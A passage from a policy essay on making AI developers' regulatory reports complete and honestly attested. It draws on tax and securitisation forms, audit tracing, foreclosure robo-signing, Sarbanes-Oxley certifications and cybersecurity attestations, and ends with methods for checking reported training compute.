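IRS managers told the inspectors that they treated a blank as "No", but the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the programme, considered such a form incomplete and said the IRS should return it to the employee.

An employee who skipped the question may have had no other cover, missed the line, or preferred not to answer. The IRS recorded the skipped question as a denial. If the denial turned out to be wrong, the employee could truthfully say they had never made it.

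In the University of Texas System's *Chief Audit Executive Risk Assessment Certification*, an institution's head of internal audit certifies that, to their knowledge, the institution has properly dealt with all known frauds "except as follows". A footnote tells the signer to write "NONE" if there are no exceptions, which is a nil statement, an explicit entry that there was nothing to report. A signer who writes "NONE" has made a claim that someone can prove false, whereas one who leaves the space empty has arguably said nothing about exceptions.

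California's internal-use reports could use the same footnote. The law calls for a summary of "any assessment", so if D made no assessment last quarter, it may have nothing to send. An official who receives nothing can't tell whether D made no assessment or made one and didn't send it.

"None" should not become the answer to everything, however. D's regulator needs at least four separate entries, each with its own explanation:

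| Entry | What D claims | What D must add |
|---|---|---|
| None | D looked and found nothing | Where it looked, and for what period |
| Not tested | D did not run the test, or did not finish it | The reason, how far the test got, and any partial results |
| Not known | D does not have the information | What it did to find out, and when it expects an answer |
| Withheld | D has the information and is keeping it back | The legal ground, and who holds the full text |

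European finance has used a system like this for years. In a securitisation, a lender bundles loans such as mortgages and sells investors a claim on the repayments. The seller must report on the loans using templates from ESMA, the EU's financial-markets regulator. If data are missing, the seller enters a code for the reason. ND1 means the lender never collected the information because its lending criteria did not require it. ND2 means the lender collected it but did not load it into its reporting system, and ND3 means the lender put it in a different system. ND4 comes with the date when the information will be available, and ND5 means "not applicable".

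Some fields accept none of these codes. ESMA's *'No Data' options ND1-ND4, as well as ND5 ('Not Applicable')* (2019) explains that the company must then obtain the information, because it can't leave a field blank. ESMA also forbids companies from entering "not applicable" merely because they consider a question irrelevant to the risk. An AI regulator should copy this rule. Otherwise D could decide that its five unrun tests did not matter and mark them "not applicable", which would hide the decision the regulator most needs to see.

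The reasons also have to be specific. On the federal health form, one code covered several kinds of family change, so employees had to name the event in a remarks box. TIGTA found that 7 of the 64 forms did not name it, so nobody could tell which eligibility rules applied. Similarly, D's regulator could not tell from "Not tested: operational reasons" why a test was skipped.

### Dates, numbers and totals

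Information can also be lost between two reports that each look complete. Suppose D's second-quarter report ends on 28 June, when its staff extracted the data, and its next report starts on 1 July. An incident on 29 June would appear in neither. The regulator's portal can prevent this by starting each period at the moment the last one ended, in a stated time zone.

The reports must also count events in the same way. Suppose an incident happens on 20 June and D discovers it on 10 July. If the second-quarter report covers incidents discovered by the end of June, and the third-quarter report covers incidents that happened from July onwards, D can omit this one from both without breaking either definition. Counting all incidents by date of discovery solves the problem, provided D also gives the date each incident happened.

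Numbering helps reveal missing individual records. D can keep a register in which every test gets the next number when it is planned and keeps that number whatever happens. The 40 tests would be T-001 to T-040, and a reader of a report on 31 of them could see that nine numbers were missing. D must also state the last number it issued. Otherwise, if the nine missing tests were T-032 to T-040, the report would run from T-001 to T-031 with no visible gap.

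D's staff must number each test before its results exist. If they number only the tests they intend to report, the sequence will have no gaps even when tests have been left out. D could send the regulator a digest of the register before testing starts, and a new one whenever it adds a test.

The IRS sometimes loses packages of tax documents sent between its offices and, without such a list, cannot always identify the taxpayers whose information was in them. A transmittal form should travel with each package so that the receiver can acknowledge it, but Accounting Today's *IRS loses track of tax info between processing centers* reports that 39 of the 40 packages TIGTA checked lacked copies of the completed forms. In the health-benefits audit, by contrast, TIGTA selected 100 forms from a database and found all but one. It knew that form was missing because the database had an entry for it.

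The easiest control is to require totals. D would have to report 31 completed, five unrun and four abandoned tests out of 40, and the portal can check that the numbers add up. It should also require D to split the completed tests into passes, failures and unclear results. Readers can then see that a result reported as "31 out of 31" covers only 31 of the 40 tests.

The totals don't show whether the model would have failed the other nine tests. D may have dropped a test because it was written in a language the model doesn't support. The four tests D abandoned are more suspicious than the five it never ran, since its staff may have seen some of the model's answers before deciding to stop.

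Finally, the receiver has to refuse unfinished filings. The IRS asked a good question on its form but accepted forms that left it blank. ESMA's *Guidelines on securitisation repository data completeness and consistency thresholds* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the repositories that receive securitisation reports must check that sellers use the missing-data codes only where the rules allow them. They must also check that the submission is still sufficiently representative, to catch sellers who enter a permitted code in nearly every field.

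A refused filing should count as unfiled. Otherwise D could meet any deadline by submitting an empty form and then taking two more weeks to complete it. But the regulator should accept a report in which D has marked and explained the gaps, where the rules permit those entries.

### Why only tracing finds omissions

Suppose the form doesn't ask for totals, and an auditor has to examine D's report on the 31 passes.

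If she vouches, she asks D for the log behind each pass in the report. D produces 31 logs, and each one shows a pass. This check is useful because if D had invented two of the passes, their logs would be missing. But however long she spent on it, she would not find the other nine tests, because nothing in the report refers to them.

If she traces, she starts from D's test plan and looks for each of the 40 tests in the report. She finds 31, then looks for the logs of the other nine. Five have none, and four have logs that break off partway.

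The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1*, published with the federal inspectors general, applies the same logic to revenue. To check that recorded revenue is complete, an auditor picks shipments from a shipping log and looks for each one in the revenue records. Accountants do not use "trace" and "vouch" consistently. UWorld, which sells preparation courses for the US accountancy exam, warns students that the exam sometimes uses "trace" to mean "vouch", so they should look at the direction of the test.

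The auditor can trace a random sample of the planned tests instead of all of them. If she picks ten of the 40, she has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the nine that D left out.

The weak point of tracing is the list it starts from. GAO tells auditors to use a source that is likely to contain every item, and warns against sampling from file drawers unless they have established that the drawers hold everything. D could defeat the auditor by deleting nine lines from its test plan before she arrives. She therefore needs more than one source, and each has a different blind spot:

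| Where the auditor starts | What she finds | What she misses |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 passes in the report (vouching) | Whether D has a log for each pass | All nine omitted tests |
| The test plan (tracing) | All nine omitted tests | Any test D kept out of the plan or deleted from it |
| Logs of jobs on D's computers (tracing) | The four abandoned tests, even if D deleted them from the plan | The five tests that never ran |

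The five unrun tests are the hardest to find because they used no computing time. If D has deleted them from the plan, the auditor must look for other places where someone mentioned them. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from a research organisation, suggests this approach for model specifications, which describe how a developer intends its model to behave. A reviewer can check a specification for omissions by comparing it with the developer's advertising, the evaluations planned in its safety framework and its report to the AI Office. If D committed in its safety framework to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, and the report contains no such test, an outsider can spot the omission without visiting D's offices.

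Records dated after the report can also reveal what it left out. To find bills that a company owed at the end of the year but did not record, GAO has auditors look at what it paid in the following weeks. D's auditor could similarly look at later invoices from outside testers, bug reports and staff messages. A message from August, for example, might mention four tests that staff stopped in June and still had not finished.

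Neither direction of testing establishes whether the tests themselves were sound. Tracing is also harder for incidents because nobody plans them, so an auditor may have to estimate how many are missing.

### Legitimate gaps

Some reports are incomplete for good reasons. The EU Code normally requires a developer to give the AI Office a full report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but only if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

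The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgement and how it decided to proceed. It must also cover any material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique, but it does not have to contain the test results. For up to three weeks, the AI Office could have D's conclusion about a model already on sale without the evidence for it. This is a generous concession, and good faith is hard to judge without the results.

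The AI Office could reduce the risk by requiring the interim report to list every field in the full report, marking each missing field "not yet available" and giving a date for it, as in ESMA's ND4 code. D's chief executive would then attest only to the fields she has filled in and the list of missing ones. The full report would need a new attestation.

The Code handles incidents better. In the first report, the developer must cover seven items, including the harm, the chain of events and the model involved, to the best of its knowledge, and record any information it does not yet have. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it. Officials therefore have a date on which to ask for each missing item, which they lack in California and the other states, where the law allows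 developers to amend an incident report but does not require it.

When a developer changes its report on a model, the Code requires a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A missing update could therefore mean either that the model has not changed or that the developer forgot to update the report. A signed one-line statement, such as "no change since version 3", would let the AI Office tell the difference.

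Repeated amendments can also effectively extend a deadline, as when a company always files on time but adds the awkward information a month later. The regulator can detect this by keeping every version of each report and checking what the company added after the first filing.

Redactions are easier to handle, because the company acknowledges having the missing information. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full report unless national security law requires a redaction. California's law requires developers to keep the full text for five years, but its section on redactions does not require them to send it to anyone. An auditor who asks for the text in the fourth year has to trust that it is the original. The developer could remove this doubt by filing a cryptographic hash of the full text with the redacted version.

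A redacted report should also show which entries had information removed. A developer may have good reason to hide how a biological-weapons test works, but it can black out the description and leave the test's number and status visible. If it deletes the whole row, readers won't know there was a redaction to question.

### The risk of box-ticking

One objection to rigid forms is that they produce box-ticking. Staff learn which entries the portal accepts and type "none" to clear error messages, much as the partner at Adeptus Partners signed for reviews he had not done. They may also overlook a serious risk because no field covers it. The fields also go out of date, which is a bigger problem for AI than for mortgages.

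ESMA's templates lend this some support. After they had been in use for several years, ESMA's *Feedback statement Securitisation disclosure templates* (2024) summarised the industry's views on revising them. One option was a complete review to simplify them substantially. ESMA later proposed a much lighter template for private deals, which would replace loan-by-loan data with aggregate figures, as PwC's *ESMA consults on revised disclosure requirements for private securitisations* describes. ESMA had evidently come to think it was asking for too much detail about some deals. This is a good argument for a short form, but a weak one against making companies explain their blanks, since a shorter form can have blanks too.

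Even a careless "none" is better than a blank because it gives the regulator a specific claim to check and a person to ask about it. Neither the Texas form nor the IRS audit provides evidence on whether having to write "none" also makes that person look harder. The regulator can make careless answers riskier by requiring D to describe where it looked and by checking a few of the "none" entries each year.

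The form can also use fixed fields for facts that are easy to count, such as tests and dates, and leave the reasoning for prose. It should end with an open question asking whether the signer knows of anything else that would change a reader's view of the model's safety. D's chief executive may not think of her nine missing tests as an incident, a failure or a redaction, but if she knew about them, she would find it hard to answer "none" to that question.

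## Who signs and what the signer must know

In roughly half of US states, a lender has to go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. Judges usually decide these cases without a trial. They rely on an affidavit, a sworn statement in which someone working for the lender confirms from personal knowledge that the borrower owes the money.

Around 2010, it emerged that many of the people signing foreclosure affidavits had no such knowledge. A foreclosure team leader at GMAC, a lender now called Ally Financial, testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month without checking the figures. That is one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day. A OneWest Bank employee spent no more than 30 seconds on a document and did not read each one before signing, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*.

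The practice became known as robo-signing. Anderson (2012) reports in *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* that inspectors from the US housing department (HUD) found flawed foreclosure procedures at all five of the largest companies handling government-insured mortgages. Those foreclosures led to 34,357 insurance claims, on which the government paid more than $4.1 billion. At Wells Fargo, staff signed hundreds of affidavits a day, and most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. Some had the title "vice president of loan documentation", but their only duty as vice president was to sign. The HUD Office of Inspector General (2012) sampled 21 Wells Fargo loans and found that nobody had verified the facts behind the affidavits for any of them.

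A signer at JPMorgan Chase told a court that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Developer D's chief executive is in much the same position, because she could not have counted the 9 × 10^25 operations herself.

It is less clear how many of the affidavits were wrong. GMAC said in a statement, reproduced in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, that it believed that the contents were accurate and that the error was procedural. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators partly supported this after reviewing about 2,800 files at 14 companies. They found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was keeping up with a trial repayment plan.

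But the regulators did not analyse each loan's full payment history, so they could have missed payments that a bank had credited wrongly. HUD's inspectors found worse problems at Chase. Only four of the 36 cases they reviewed had documents showing the amount owed, and the amount was inaccurate in three of those, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the other 32 are more worrying because nobody could tell from the bank's documents whether the affidavit was right.

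### What the 2012 settlement required

In February 2012, the five companies settled with the federal government and 49 states. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* values the settlement at about $25 billion, mostly in relief for borrowers. The companies also agreed to follow more than 300 standards for handling mortgages, including detailed rules on affidavits.

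Those rules still required personal knowledge, but the signer could gain it by reviewing the company's records. If one person did not know all the facts, the company had to use separate affidavits from people who did. A signer could include something they only believed to be true if the document identified it as a belief. The form had to be complete when they signed it.

Other rules addressed why people had signed blindly. The companies had to employ enough staff, give them reasonable time to verify each document, and stop paying volume bonuses that encouraged haste. These working conditions are easy to overlook when designing a form, but a stricter declaration would not have helped the man who had 72 seconds per affidavit.

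The settlement also had an independent monitor, Joseph Smith, a former banking regulator. Each company set up an internal review group, separate from its mortgage business, to test samples of the company's work every quarter. Outside firms then repeated part of this testing (Smith, 2013, *Monitor's Report Regarding Compliance by Defendant Bank of America, N.A.*). In the first quarter of 2013, Bank of America's group tested 337 loans to see whether staff had prepared the affidavits properly. An accounting firm repeated the test on 202 of them, and a second firm rechecked some of the first firm's work.

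The bank passed that test, which allowed an error rate of up to 5 percent. It failed a similar test of affidavits used in bankruptcy cases, with an error rate of 8.4 percent, or about 22 of the 262 loans tested. The bank filed its results in May but did not report this failure until it revised them in September.

The accountants relied on the bank to compile the lists of loans from which the samples came. They examined its procedures for doing so, but the settlement did not require the monitor to verify that the bank's records were accurate and complete, so a bank could have passed by leaving its worst loans off the lists.

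Something similar happened at Ocwen, another mortgage company, which accepted the same affidavit rules in a later *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014). In May 2014, an employee reported serious problems in its internal review group. American Banker's *Ocwen Loan Reviews Faulted by Monitor After Whistleblower Report* reports that the people who picked loans for review were not independent of management, although the court required them to be. The monitor stopped relying on part of the group's work and hired another accounting firm, McGladrey, to retest the measures he considered at risk.

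Smith (2015), in *Ocwen Compliance Update*, reports that 17 people at McGladrey spent about 12,379 hours on the retest. Their results did not differ significantly from Ocwen's for all but one measure in one quarter. Ocwen's testers had mostly been right, but the monitor could only establish that by paying to have the work redone, and he might not have checked without the employee's report.

### How company accounts reach the chief executive

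Chief executives of public companies have a harder problem than mortgage staff because no one person can review all the records behind a large company's accounts. Even so, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report under two separate sections.

Under section 302, each signing officer states that they have reviewed the report. They state that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing whose absence would make its statements misleading, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's controls, which must ensure that important information reaches them. They must say that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors and the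 board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

The part about certifying controls is the cleverest, because a chief executive who says nobody told her about a false figure is admitting that the system she certified did not work.

Section 906 requires a shorter statement, backed by criminal penalties, that the report fully complies with the securities laws' reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. The sections overlap but treat omissions differently. Section 302's wording is close to that of the rule in the Macquarie case, which covers half-truths but not pure omissions. D's chief executive could arguably sign a similar statement while nine tests were missing from her report. Section 906's promise of full compliance is wider, because a report that lacks a required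 item does not comply.

The Act doesn't specify how the chief executive should check whether all this is true. Many companies use sub-certifications, in which lower-level managers sign statements about their own parts of the report. At D, the engineers who run the computers might certify the job logs to the head of computing, who would then certify the training figure to the chief executive. The heads of testing and security would do the same for their sections.

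Sub-certification can give the signer better information than she could gather alone. It also gives her managers a reason to speak up, since their own names are on the forms. But it can also let her use those forms to make the Chase employee's defence, that she relied on others to check the facts.

One weakness is the phrase "to the best of my knowledge", which protects a manager who never looked just as well as an honest one who missed something. If everyone in the chain uses it, the chief executive may receive signed forms that mean only that nobody noticed a problem.

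The chain can also leave out a department. Suppose D's pre-training team correctly certifies 9 × 10^25 operations and its reinforcement-learning team correctly certifies 2 × 10^25. If the head of computing is responsible only for the first team, the report shows 9 × 10^25, even though everyone who signed beneath it was honest. Someone has to certify that the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and that it includes every team.

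Details also get lost as reports move up the company. An engineer who stopped four safety tests may say so on his form. His manager collects 12 forms and truthfully tells the chief executive that all 12 have arrived, but doesn't mention the stopped tests, which she needed to know about.

Errors also accumulate. If 20 managers each certify one part of a report, and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36 percent, assuming their mistakes are independent. A chief executive who signs because every manager is almost certain of one part should be much less certain of the whole report.

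None of this helps much when the managers are lying. At HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, staff invented billions of dollars of earnings over several years. All five of its past finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, was the first person tried under the new certification rules. Several of his subordinates testified that he knew about the fraud. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him of every charge. The certificate did not show what he knew when he signed it.

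### Did certification make company reports better?

In the summer of 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of several hundred of the largest US companies to swear to their recent accounts. Two studies tested whether investors reacted. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied the 42 banking groups covered by the order. Share prices rose at the banks that certified before the deadline but not at those that waited for it. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied a broader set of companies and found essentially no reaction.

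Both results could be right, since outsiders find banks particularly hard to value and might learn more from a sworn statement. But share prices only reflect what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) comes closer to that question. Companies can raise their reported profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. The study found that this manipulation grew until 2002 and then declined, while companies did more to raise profits through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An accurate report of those decisions could pass any certification.

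The study cannot isolate the effect of the signature, because the same Act created the PCAOB and required companies to assess their financial controls, and the scandals had already frightened many managers. Evidence from audit firms is also mixed. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found higher fees and signs of better audits after Britain began requiring the partner in charge to sign audit reports by name. Blay and colleagues (2014) found no improvement after a similar change in the Netherlands.

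An AI regulator should therefore expect at most a modest benefit from a named signature. It should also expect some developers to respond as the companies in the 2008 study did, by changing their conduct so that an unflattering fact never arises. For example, D could avoid reporting a failed safety test by not planning the test.

### Letting a company admit that it falls short

Sarbanes-Oxley's certificates have a fixed text, which suits a company whose accounts are in order. Three US cybersecurity schemes had to deal with companies that meet most of the requirements but not all.

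| Scheme | Who signs | What they state | What a company with gaps can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's rule for financial firms | The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security | The firm materially complied last year, or it did not | Sign the second version, which lists and explains the gaps |
| Defence contractors' affirmation | A senior official responsible for compliance | The contractor has put the required security measures in place and will maintain them | At the higher security levels, fix a limited set of gaps within 180 days under a conditional status |
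| Federal software security form | The chief executive or an authorised employee | The company consistently follows a list of secure development practices | Tell the government agency which practices it does not follow and how it will fix this |

New York's financial regulator introduced its cybersecurity rule in 2017. At first, companies could only certify compliance in the yearly filing, so a bank with a known gap could either sign a false statement or miss the filing. In 2021, for example, the regulator found that National Securities Corporation had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

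The regulator amended the rule in 2023. A firm that did not comply must now file an acknowledgement that names each section it failed to meet, describes how it fell short, and either gives a timetable for fixing the problem or confirms that the firm has already fixed it. A firm that certifies compliance must have enough data and documents to demonstrate it and must keep them for five years.

This is the best of the three models for AI reports. It makes reporting noncompliance as easy as reporting compliance. Two people sign, one with authority over the whole firm and one who should understand the details. It also comes from the department that will receive New York's AI filings. Its weakness is the word "materially", which leaves each firm to judge which gaps matter. An AI regulator could avoid this by asking developers to report every gap and letting them explain why they consider some minor.

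The defence department began the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification after audits found that contractors did not consistently follow the security rules they had agreed to. Contractors now assess themselves or undergo an outside assessment, depending on how sensitive the information they handle is. A senior official of the contractor affirms compliance after each assessment and every year. The department has been adding the requirement to contracts in phases since November 2025.

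At the higher security levels, an assessment is valid for three years, and between assessments the government relies on the official's yearly affirmation. This at least stops a contractor from treating an old assessment as permanent. But the official affirms that the contractor "has implemented and will maintain" the measures, which combines a statement of fact with a promise. If a contractor drops a measure in March, it is hard to say whether January's affirmation was false or the contractor broke the promise later. D's chief executive should therefore attest only to what has already happened.

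The software form grew out of a security breach. In 2020, the US government learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and that several federal agencies had installed the update. It later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. President Biden ordered the government to buy software only from companies that developed it securely, and in 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect attestations from those companies that they did. The cybersecurity agency CISA published the common form in March 2024.

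By January 2026, the budget office had withdrawn its instructions requiring agencies to ask for the form. It said the process was unproven and burdensome and had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

The complaint was partly fair, because the government had no routine way to find out whether the attestations were true. Shortly before leaving office, Biden ordered CISA to start validating them, but President Trump cancelled that order within months. The form had been in use for less than two years, too short a time to show whether it made software safer. But its history does show that an attestation requirement is hard to defend when nobody checks the attestations, because companies resent the paperwork and officials have no findings to justify it.

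### Signing first and signing last

For several years, behavioural scientists suggested moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top as an easy way to make reports more honest. Shu and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, argued that people who sign first have honesty in mind while they fill in the rest. In a laboratory experiment with 101 people, 37 percent of those who signed at the top overstated their results on a set of puzzles, against 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also reported a field experiment with a car insurer, covering 13,488 policies. Customers who signed first declared about 10 percent more miles driven than those who signed at the end, even though declaring more miles would raise their premiums.

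Some government agencies adopted the idea of having people sign at the top of a form. This would have been a poor choice for an attestation, because a person who signs at the top before filling in the form has pre-signed it.

Signing first probably never reduced dishonesty. Kristal and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, tested the same idea in five experiments with 4,559 people in total, then repeated the original laboratory experiment with 1,235. They found no effect of signing first. All five researchers behind the 2012 paper were on the team, so hostility to the idea can't explain the result. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. The bloggers later reported signs of tampering in the data from the first laboratory experiment too.

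A promise to be honest may still help if it has the right content. In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The participants played a game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Ten oaths raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect. The experts and laypeople whom the team asked could not predict which oaths would work best.

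This study is much better evidence than the 2012 paper, with more than 200 times as many people as that paper's main laboratory experiment. But the participants were anonymous, played for small sums and made their choice soon after reading the oath. A chief executive with lawyers, a share price to protect and three months between reports may respond differently to an oath.

The two sets of results are compatible because Kristal and colleagues compared signing the same kind of statement earlier or later, while Zickfeld and colleagues compared making a promise with making none. A regulator could reasonably ask D's staff to take an oath before they begin collecting data, such as "I will record every test, including those that fail or stop early". It is better to ask the people who compile the report than the chief executive, because they decide what goes into the first draft.

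The oath should be separate from the attestation, however, and cannot replace it. D's staff can sign a promise before any results exist, but they must not sign the attestation until the content freeze. If D's portal accepted one signature for both, staff would again be signing the attestation before the report was final.

### A statement for Developer D's signer

Suppose D has found its missing operations and tests and frozen a corrected report for the second quarter. Its chief executive could then sign something like this:

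> I am the chief executive of Developer D. On 15 July, I read all of D's report for April to June, including the attachments, in the version with the digest shown below. The head of pre-training confirmed the figure of 9 × 10^25 operations from the job logs, and the head of reinforcement learning confirmed 2 × 10^25. The head of computing confirmed that no other training belongs in the total of 1.1 × 10^26. I checked the addition but not the logs. The head of testing confirmed that D planned 40 safety tests, completed 31, abandoned four and never ran five. I read her reasons for the nine gaps and the partial results of the four abandoned tests. The head of security confirmed that her team searched the incident register and staff reports for the whole quarter and found no critical incident. I did not repeat the search. We do not know how the model would have performed on the nine unfinished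 tests. We have no complete log for one group of computers from 3 to 5 May, and have estimated its use from the supplier's invoice. Apart from these gaps, the report contains every item the rules require. I asked each person named here whether anything else would make it false, incomplete or misleading. They named nothing else, and I know of nothing else.

This is longer than most certificates, but D's chief executive can know that everything in it is true. She claims to have read a document, done one sum and asked specific people specific questions, not to have counted operations. An auditor can ask those people whether she questioned them.

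Each person named should sign a sub-certification of their own section in the same frozen version of the report and state what they examined. The portal should attach these in full instead of a summary from the chief executive's office. That way, any exception the head of testing writes reaches the chief executive and the regulator in her own words. The regulator should also ask for a sub-certification of every total, like the one the head of computing gives here.

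So much detail makes the signer an easier target, as company lawyers would probably object, but it also protects her. If the head of pre-training gave her a false figure, the statement shows that she asked the right person and relied on the answer. Such a record would also help D meet the reasonableness test in the state laws' good-faith exemption.

The paragraph on unknowns is the easiest to abuse. A cautious lawyer might fill it with everything D has not proved, leaving the chief executive to vouch for very little. The regulator can limit this by requiring the same explanations that the form requires for a "not known" entry. Some facts should not qualify as unknown, such as how many tests D planned. If D cannot give that number, it should have to file an acknowledgement that its records are inadequate, as a New York bank would.

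The chief executive also needs a way to refuse to attest. If she learns on 15 July that the head of testing left out a failure, she should be able to file the report on time with a signed note explaining what is wrong with it. Otherwise the deadline gives her a reason to sign anyway, or to stop asking questions the day before so that she doesn't learn of a problem.

An incident report due within 72 hours needs a much shorter statement. The head of security may be a better signer than the chief executive, since she will probably know more directly what happened. She could state what her team has confirmed, what it only believes and what it is still investigating. The 2012 mortgage rules also let signers include what they believed as well as what they knew, so long as they made clear which was which.

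## Checking reports of computing power used

Developer D's chief executive can truthfully say that her head of pre-training gave her a figure of 9 × 10^25 operations, but the figure may still be wrong. An auditor can estimate the number of operations from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it. For D, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the US threshold.

The training-compute figure is the total number of additions and multiplications used to adjust a model's parameters, or weights, during training. Legislators use it as a rough guide to how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be. A developer can calculate it before the model exists, unlike the result of a safety test.

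The states' threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25. When a model crosses it, the Commission presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The state definitions don't allow for such evidence, so a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs poorly.

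D's figure is nine times the European threshold, so only its status in the United States is in doubt. Few companies are in this position yet. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Two estimates that disagree

D's model is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). As the model reads a token, each parameter needs about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations for each parameter and token:

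C ≈ 6 × P × T

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens. D's model has 5 × 10^11 parameters and trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, so C is 9 × 10^25 operations.

The other estimate ignores the model and starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches. D's records show 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Multiplying the four values gives about 1.56 × 10^26 operations, 73 percent more than the first estimate.

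At 40 percent utilisation, those chips need only 52 days to do 9 × 10^25 operations, so the auditor should ask what the chips did for the other 38 days. D might answer that they were slower than the records suggest, since 23 percent utilisation over the full 90 days would also give 9 × 10^25. Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to argue about, so she needs the measurements behind it.

Peak speed is also easy to get wrong, because many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If D trained in the 8-bit format but its engineers used the 16-bit speed in the formula, their result could be off by a factor of two.

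An auditor using the first formula can count the parameters in the model file, but she can't work out how many tokens the model processed from the size of the training data alone, because developers often use the same data repeatedly. In an example from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, a model went through 61 billion training tokens 164 times, so the right number for the formula is about 10 trillion.

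The formula also needs adjusting for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, discusses how difficult it is to estimate compute for complex designs and calls for standard methods.

### Reconciling the two figures

Neither estimate is necessarily wrong, because they measure different things. The first covers one successful training run. The second covers everything the chips did in 90 days, provided that the 40 percent comes from counters on the chips that register every operation. (Engineers also use a narrower kind of utilisation that leaves out repeated work, so the auditor has to ask which one D used.)

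A reconciliation lists everything that makes up the difference of 6.56 × 10^25 operations, and how each law treats it. D's might look like this, in units of 10^25 operations:

| What the chips did | Operations | State laws | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 9.00 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 2.00 | Counts | Counts |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | 3.00 | Unclear | Need not count |
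| A failed run that D deleted | 0.90 | Unclear | Probably need not count |
| Safety tests | 0.30 | Probably doesn't count | Need not count |
| Unexplained | 0.36 | Depends on what it was | Depends on what it was |
| Total | 15.56 | | |

The second row alone puts D over the US threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts "other material modifications" to a model, as do the New York and Illinois laws.

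Repeated work is the largest unclear item. During training, a chip has to keep intermediate results until it adjusts the parameters. These take up a lot of memory, so engineers often discard them and recalculate them later. Doing this once for every token adds two operations to the usual six, which is where D's 3 × 10^25 comes from. The extra can be larger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations that took 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips.

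The Commission lets developers leave this work out. The state laws refer to the computing power used to train the model and make no such exception. Read literally, they would put D's original run at 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold before any reinforcement learning is counted. D's lawyers would presumably reply that the repetition adds nothing to the model, and I expect many engineers would agree.

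A rule from New York's office could settle the point in a sentence.

Failed runs are harder to classify. Suppose D trained for five days, found a fault in the data, deleted the weights and started again. The state laws don't mention failed runs, and D could argue that those five days did not train the model it released. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but not work that helped only by teaching the staff something. A deleted run seems to fall under that exclusion. But if D had resumed training from a copy of the weights saved on the fourth day, the first four days would count.

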